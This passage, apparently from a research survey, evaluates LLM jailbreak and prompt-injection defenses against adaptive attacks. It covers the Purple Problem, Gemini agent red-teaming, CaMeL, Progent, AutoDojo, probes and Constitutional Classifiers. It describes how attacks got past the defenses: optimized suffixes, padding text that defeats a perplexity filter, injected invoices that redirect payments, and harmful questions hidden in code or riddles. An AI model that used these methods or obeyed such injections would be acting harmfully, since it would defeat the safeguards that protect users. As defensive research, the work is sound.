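In research on adversarial images, an attacker could change each pixel by at most a set amount, often 8/255 of its range, and success meant a wrong label. Nobody has a comparable definition of a "harmful" reply, and a jailbreak can be any text. It also isn't obvious what should count as an attack. For example, a model that repeats harmful text on request has produced harmful text, but has given the user no new information.

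Without a definition or a limit on the attacker, defenders can't prove guarantees like those for small changes to images. Evaluation is also harder because companies update their models without announcement, so a result from one month may not hold the next.

The claim about definitions applies better to jailbreaks than to prompt injection. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that an injection's goal is often clear and that a program can check whether it was achieved, for example whether an email was sent. But the prompt-injection defenses in the 2025 test also failed.

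The Purple Problem tests the claim more directly. Kim and colleagues defined an unsafe reply as any reply containing the word "purple", so that the definition was not vague. They fine-tuned three open models of about seven billion parameters to avoid the word, using questions that invite it, such as what color red and blue make. With the better of two training methods, all three models avoided the word on every ordinary test question. When a GCG suffix was added to the questions, the fine-tuned models avoided it at most 3.5% of the time.

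Kim and colleagues then trained the models on ten such suffixes. The retrained models resisted new suffixes made for the earlier versions 100% of the time. When the attack optimized suffixes against the retrained models, the models avoided the word in 8.7%, 0% and 7.7% of cases. The last figure is for Llama-2-chat, where the attack worked only after the researchers dropped the chat formatting used in training, which the attacker in the 2023 test couldn't change.

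Defenses that process the input did little better. One had ChatGPT paraphrase each question to destroy any adversarial suffix, so the attackers asked the paraphraser to copy the suffix exactly. Another rejected improbable text, so they put five copies of a bland story about grocery shopping in front of the attack.

Training and input filters failed even with a clear definition, so vagueness can't fully explain their failure. But as Kim and colleagues note, a few lines of code that search the output for "purple" enforce the ban perfectly. Nobody can write such code for "harmful". The experiment therefore indirectly supports the first claim, since the one method that works depends on having a definition.

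Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers state whether a paper aims to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. A fuzzy notion of harm can work for the first goal. For the second, they say researchers should pick a formal, well-defined problem, as the image researchers did, so that others can measure progress on it.

### Objections and replies

**Real attackers have limited budgets.** Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue that a defender needs only to make attacks cost more than they are worth. A success rate doesn't measure this, because it is 100% whether every attack succeeds on the first attempt or the tenth. They propose measuring the computation an attack needs. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) caps the number of queries for a similar reason, and also because repeated suspicious queries may get an attacker noticed.

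Nasr and colleagues reply that they deliberately set aside the resources an attack requires. This is a strong reply for most of the twelve defenses, because the search usually needed few queries.

The compute measurements also do little to support the defenders' case. GCG needed 20 times as much compute on the largest Qwen2.5 model that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested as on the smallest, but an attack using ready-made jailbreak templates needed only 2.8 times as much, so an attacker would use the templates. Even GCG took only 3 to 10 hours on a single GPU for 200 harmful requests, or roughly one to three minutes each, though these were small models.

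The objection still holds for anyone deciding what to deploy. A defense that makes an attack take many times more effort is worth having, but a test with an unlimited attacker doesn't measure that benefit. In the Purple Problem, training made one model harder to break, increasing the suffix from 20 tokens to 300 and the search from 100 steps to 2,300.

**Human tests can't be reproduced.** Testers differ in skill and effort, and nobody can run the same contest twice. This matters little when the testers break a defense, because anyone with access to the same system can try the attack they found. Tramèr and colleagues released code for all thirteen of their attacks for this purpose. With closed models, an unannounced update can make even this check impossible.

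The objection is much stronger when the testers fail, or when someone wants to rank two defenses. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates are comparable only if they accurately measure the same thing. Often they don't, since one paper may count single attempts and another the best of many. *Fair ASR* (2026) notes a similar problem in automated tests, where many comparisons leave each attack on its original search settings, so the budgets differ.

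A written protocol partly solves this problem, though the people who carry it out will still vary in ingenuity. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) provides one, which specifies the targets, the kinds of attack, the measurements and an attacker who knows the defense's policy.

One objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this is probably true in general, but say it describes average attacks and that the worst case has barely improved. For example, GPT-5 Mini with no added defense resisted the static attack but not the adaptive search.

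That is a good reason to distrust progress measured with old attacks. It doesn't show that there has been no progress, and the paper's title goes further than its argument. For instance, the same search mostly failed against the model that Chen, Peng and colleagues retrained.

One objection is that blocking one behavior everywhere should be easier than classifying images. An image classifier has to label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, while a model that must never explain how to build a bomb doesn't have to judge when the explanation is appropriate. Rando and colleagues answer that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. They also doubt methods for detecting bad behavior from signs inside the network, because similar detectors for images eventually failed.

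The reply is convincing against those methods, since Circuit Breakers, which works on a model's internal processing, failed against every attack target in the 2025 test. It is less convincing against output checks, which fully solved the Purple Problem. The strength of the objection depends on whether a program can recognize the forbidden behavior. The objection has little bearing on prompt injection, where deleting a file is fine if the user asked for it and harmful otherwise.

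**Layered, partly secret systems may reduce failures enough.** Rando and colleagues agree that such systems have clearly protected users. But they worry that secrecy keeps outsiders from testing the systems properly, which they say has led to serious breaches in other areas of security. The 2019 guidelines from Carlini and colleagues allow some secrets, such as a password-like key, but not the design of a filter. The defender must be able to replace a secret easily, and an attacker must not be able to work it out by querying the system.

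Nasr and colleagues write that stacking more filters doesn't solve the underlying problem, though their results show that it can help. The search attack succeeded in 96% of scenarios against Meta-SecAlign alone and in 64% with PIGuard added, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73% to 38%. They also acknowledge that filters stop unsophisticated attackers. The case against secrecy is strong when a company offers its system as proof of security, but it doesn't refute a company's narrower claim to have fewer incidents, which outsiders have little means of checking.

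## Defenses that have held up better under adaptive attack

Several defenses, including the model that Chen, Peng and colleagues retrained, have done better than the twelve in the 2025 test. Much of the progress has come from hardened models, which developers train to resist injections without an outside filter, and from restricted agents, whose actions are limited by rules outside the model. Companies have also built better classifiers for catching jailbreaks. All of these defenses have faced some kind of adaptive attack, but the attackers' budgets and knowledge varied greatly.

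### Hardened models

Static injections stopped working on the leading models around the middle of 2025, according to Kurakin and colleagues. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Mateusz Dziemian and colleagues describe a public contest on the Gray Swan Arena platform in which human attackers still got past the defenses of frontier models. By the fall of 2026, attacks from that contest succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

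Against a newer model, though, these attacks are static too, because the contestants wrote them against other models. Kurakin and colleagues built an attacker that adapts to each target. Sixteen agents, in eight teams of two, work on the same scenario at once. Each agent can try up to 20 injections on the target, for a total of at most 320 queries. The agents see the score of every attempt, post notes to a shared whiteboard and look up the best injections so far. Each team starts with a description of a strategy, usually one that worked on an older Gemini model.

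Each of the 100 scenarios gives the target tools from two unrelated areas. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and an injection in the booking system's reply has to make the model record vital signs in a health tracker. The attack succeeds only if the model calls the right tool with almost exactly the right values.

The table shows the share of scenarios in which each target resisted every attempt.

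| Target | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon is much harder to attack than the other models, and the three open-weight models were the easiest. But a tester whose only attacker was Gemini 3.8 Flash would have concluded that Argon was secure. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 did little better as attackers, and Argon resisted them in about 97% of scenarios. When Argon attacked itself, it was better than those three at making the unwanted tool call look like something the user's task required.

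A larger query budget would probably have broken Argon in more scenarios, since the search broke it in 13 within the first 150 queries and in 21 more over the next 170. The attackers were also limited because they couldn't carry lessons from one scenario to the next. When Kurakin and colleagues let the agents save successful strategies for later scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance to attacks by Argon within 150 queries fell from 34% to 5%. They don't report a similar result with Argon as the target.

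The test also makes the models look worse than they would in use, because the attackers' goals were harmless and a model couldn't resist an attack by recognizing that an action was dangerous. Kurakin and colleagues chose such goals to measure whether a model follows injected instructions at all. Their experiment didn't include chains of actions, but they argue that an attacker could combine harmless steps into a harmful operation, as ransomware does when it lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals.

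Google also ran the main test without the filters that normally surround Gemini. In a smaller test with the filters on, a version of the attack broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries. That is far fewer than in the main test, but the goals, the attacker and the budget also changed, so it's unclear how much the filters contributed. Outsiders can't easily check the results because Google tested its own models in a configuration it doesn't sell.

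Retrying also works against other companies' hardened models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, so some of the tasks must have been much harder to attack than others.

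### Training against fresh attacks

Meta-SecAlign and StruQ have a weakness because they learned from only a few fixed attacks, and OpenAI has used self-play to avoid it. In *GPT-Red* (2026), Eric Wallace, Nasr and colleagues train an attacker model with reinforcement learning and use its attacks to make the defending model more robust. Training against newly generated attacks had also helped image classifiers.

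Retraining a model on known attacks works only if the attacks differ in substance. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment in which researchers retrained the small model Qwen3-4B separately on attacks from two automated tools, one of which had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. They then tried three new attacks on each retrained model, using 40 tasks already known to be weak spots. The most successful attack hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks, compared with 11 for the other model.

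The larger collection produced the weaker model in three of the four setups, though the sample is small. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few successful tricks. Their own training system, PIPETTE, rewards the attacker for finding new techniques and teaches the model to check whether each action serves the user's request. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still exploited up to 10% of the 40 weak spots.

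### The email challenge

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge in which anyone could email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal the contents of a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and nobody got the secrets. The only added defense was a few lines in the prompt that told the assistant never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email.

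Six thousand independent failures would put the success rate per email below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. But that estimate applies to the emails people happened to send, and the senders had little chance to improve them. Irarrázaval had told the assistant not to reply, because replies cost too much, so most attackers couldn't learn how close they had come, but people in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran could watch the assistant's reasoning and tool calls.

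After about 500 emails, the assistant also wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. When it read emails in batches, a few obvious attacks made it suspicious of the rest, so Irarrázaval had to have it read each one separately. Irarrázaval became less worried about prompt injection, but with an unlimited budget would let the assistant answer every email, because an exchange of 20 emails is more dangerous than 20 separate attempts.

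### CaMeL, a restricted agent

Restricting an agent can stop an injection even if the agent doesn't recognize it. Database programmers faced a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. They solved it by fixing the structure of each database query before inserting the user's text, so the text could no longer act as a command.

CaMeL applies this idea to agents. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Five of them, including Carlini and Tramèr, also worked on the 2025 attack study. The system works roughly like this:

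1. A "privileged" language model sees only the user's request and writes a program that specifies which tools to call.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted document, a "quarantined" model, which can't call any tools, extracts it.
3. The software keeps track of where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks those labels against a security policy and blocks calls that violate it.

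Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a bill. An injection in the bill might tell the agent to email the user's bank statements to a stranger, but the program contains no step for sending email, so the attack fails. The injection could also replace the payee's account number. Because the payment is part of the plan, only the policy can stop this, for example by refusing to pay an account number that came from an untrusted file, though that rule would also block legitimate bills.

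Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of the 2025 test because they expected their attack to fail in most scenarios. That makes sense for injections that need an extra action, since no wording can add a step to a finished program, but the same reasoning doesn't cover mistakes in the policies. CaMeL's designers also found side channels that can leak private information. For instance, an outsider can sometimes infer a secret from whether the agent took some visible action. The labels are also wrong from the start if someone tricks the user into pasting untrusted text into the request.

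### What AutoDojo found

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests CaMeL and nine other defenses on five models with an automated adaptive attack. Over six rounds, a language model uses earlier injections and their scores to infer the likely type of defense and write a new injection. An injection's score is the number of different user requests for which it works, because an attacker who plants text on a web page doesn't know what the next user will ask for.

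These are some of the results on GPT-4o-mini. Attack success is the share of 389 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal.

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT (restricted agent) | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
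| Progent (restricted agent) | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| CaMeL (restricted agent) | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The adaptive attack sometimes does worse than the static one because Ma and colleagues made it return a new injection even when an old one worked better. A real attacker could use whichever was best.

In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill. The PIGuard filter deleted most of the static injection, a message ordering a transfer. The adaptive version looked like an ordinary invoice with a notice that the payee's account had changed. It contained no obvious instruction, so PIGuard left it in place and the agent paid the attacker.

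CaMeL had the best security on the five models taken together, with adaptive attack success between 0% and 1.8%. The adaptive attack beat the static one by at most 0.2 percentage points on any model. But CaMeL also lowered the completion rate on ordinary tasks by 25 to 51 percentage points, depending on the model. Its designers reported a much smaller loss with OpenAI's o3, from 84% without the defense to 77% with it under attack, and nearly three times the token use. Better models may write better programs, which could explain some of the difference.

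Progent interferes less with ordinary tasks. A language model turns the user's request into rules about which tool calls the agent may make, and a separate program enforces them. Across the five models, adaptive attacks succeeded between 0.5% and 7.7% of the time, and the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed fell by 3.5 to 10.6 percentage points. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, the share that GPT-4o-mini completed fell from 46.7% to 6.7%, while 12.7% of adaptive attacks still succeeded. Ma and colleagues didn't test CaMeL on AgentDyn because it needs extensive handwritten policies for each set of tools.

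Attacks succeeded most often when requests were loosely specified. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, Ma and colleagues found that adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request named the action and all its details, 31.1% when it left details such as a payee to a document, and 54.2% when it left the action itself open, as in "do everything on my to-do list." Progent mostly removed this pattern, although on DeepSeek-v4-Flash attacks still succeeded in 5 of the 24 cases with an open action. Those 24 cases come from only four user tasks, so the percentages for open actions are rough.

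AutoDojo is a much weaker test than the one Nasr and colleagues recommend. Its attacker doesn't know which defense it faces and gets only six rounds. Against PIGuard on Gemini-2.5 Flash, it succeeded only 4.6% of the time, whereas the 2025 search broke PIGuard in 71% of scenarios on Gemini-2.5 Pro. The two figures measure different things, but they show that a low AutoDojo score is weak evidence that a defense will withstand stronger attacks. For Progent and DRIFT, Ma and colleagues also developed the attacks against a cheaper helper model than the one in the final test, which probably made the attacks less effective.

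*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses*, a paper from the security company LaunchSafe, tests Progent on the small model Qwen2.5-7B with an attack written specifically for that defense. Progent cut the success rate of static attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but the paper tries just one handwritten attack template and leaves open whether an optimized attack would do better.

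### Classifiers against jailbreaks

Restricting an agent's tools doesn't help much when the user is the attacker and wants dangerous information, so companies screen conversations, increasingly with probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. These are numbers the model already computes while processing text, so running a probe takes very little extra compute.

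In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has deployed such probes in Gemini. The probe they selected costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to classify each request. It missed 2.4% of harmful requests disguised with known jailbreaks, but 42% of harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21% of the rewritten requests.

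Kramár and colleagues call the rewritten requests adaptive, but Gemini wrote each in a single attempt without feedback from the probe. An attacker who optimized against the probe would probably do better. The researchers acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. A more sensitive design missed only 4% of the rewritten requests but flagged 44% of long, harmless coding prompts.

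Anthropic has tested its Constitutional Classifiers much more thoroughly. It trains them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what its Claude models may and may not discuss. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but used 23.7% more compute. Attackers later got around it by scattering a harmful question through computer code, or by having the model answer in riddles and code words. The system checked questions and answers separately, and each could look harmless alone.

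Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, fixed this by judging each answer together with the question. To save money, a probe screens every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The final score is a weighted average of the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The new system increases compute use by about 1% and refused 0.05% of requests in a month of real traffic, down from 0.38% for the first version.

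Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the defense in search of a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They didn't find one, but across 198,000 attempts they found one "high-risk vulnerability," meaning a method that worked on more than five of the questions.

Testers had found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older system. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The improvement is plausible, but these counts don't firmly establish it. Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

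An automated attack soon did much better than the paid testers. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which generates universal jailbreaks. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports a test of this attack on three Claude models, using 25 harmful biology prompts and the latest classifier Anthropic had deployed. Between 92% and 100% of the attacks got past the classifier. The models lost less than 5% of their capability, whereas they lost about a third under attacks that hid the text in complex ciphers.

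Anthropic has continued to update its classifiers. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (July 2026) reported that a new classifier blocked the jailbreak technique that had led the US government to impose export controls on the models in over 99% of cases. Because the technique was already known, this is a result against a static attack.

Classifiers can still slow attacks. Davies (2025) said in *State of Jailbreaks* that the AI Security Institute had broken every frontier system it tested, but that getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Davies attributed the gains to companies' investment in safeguards, since more capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak.
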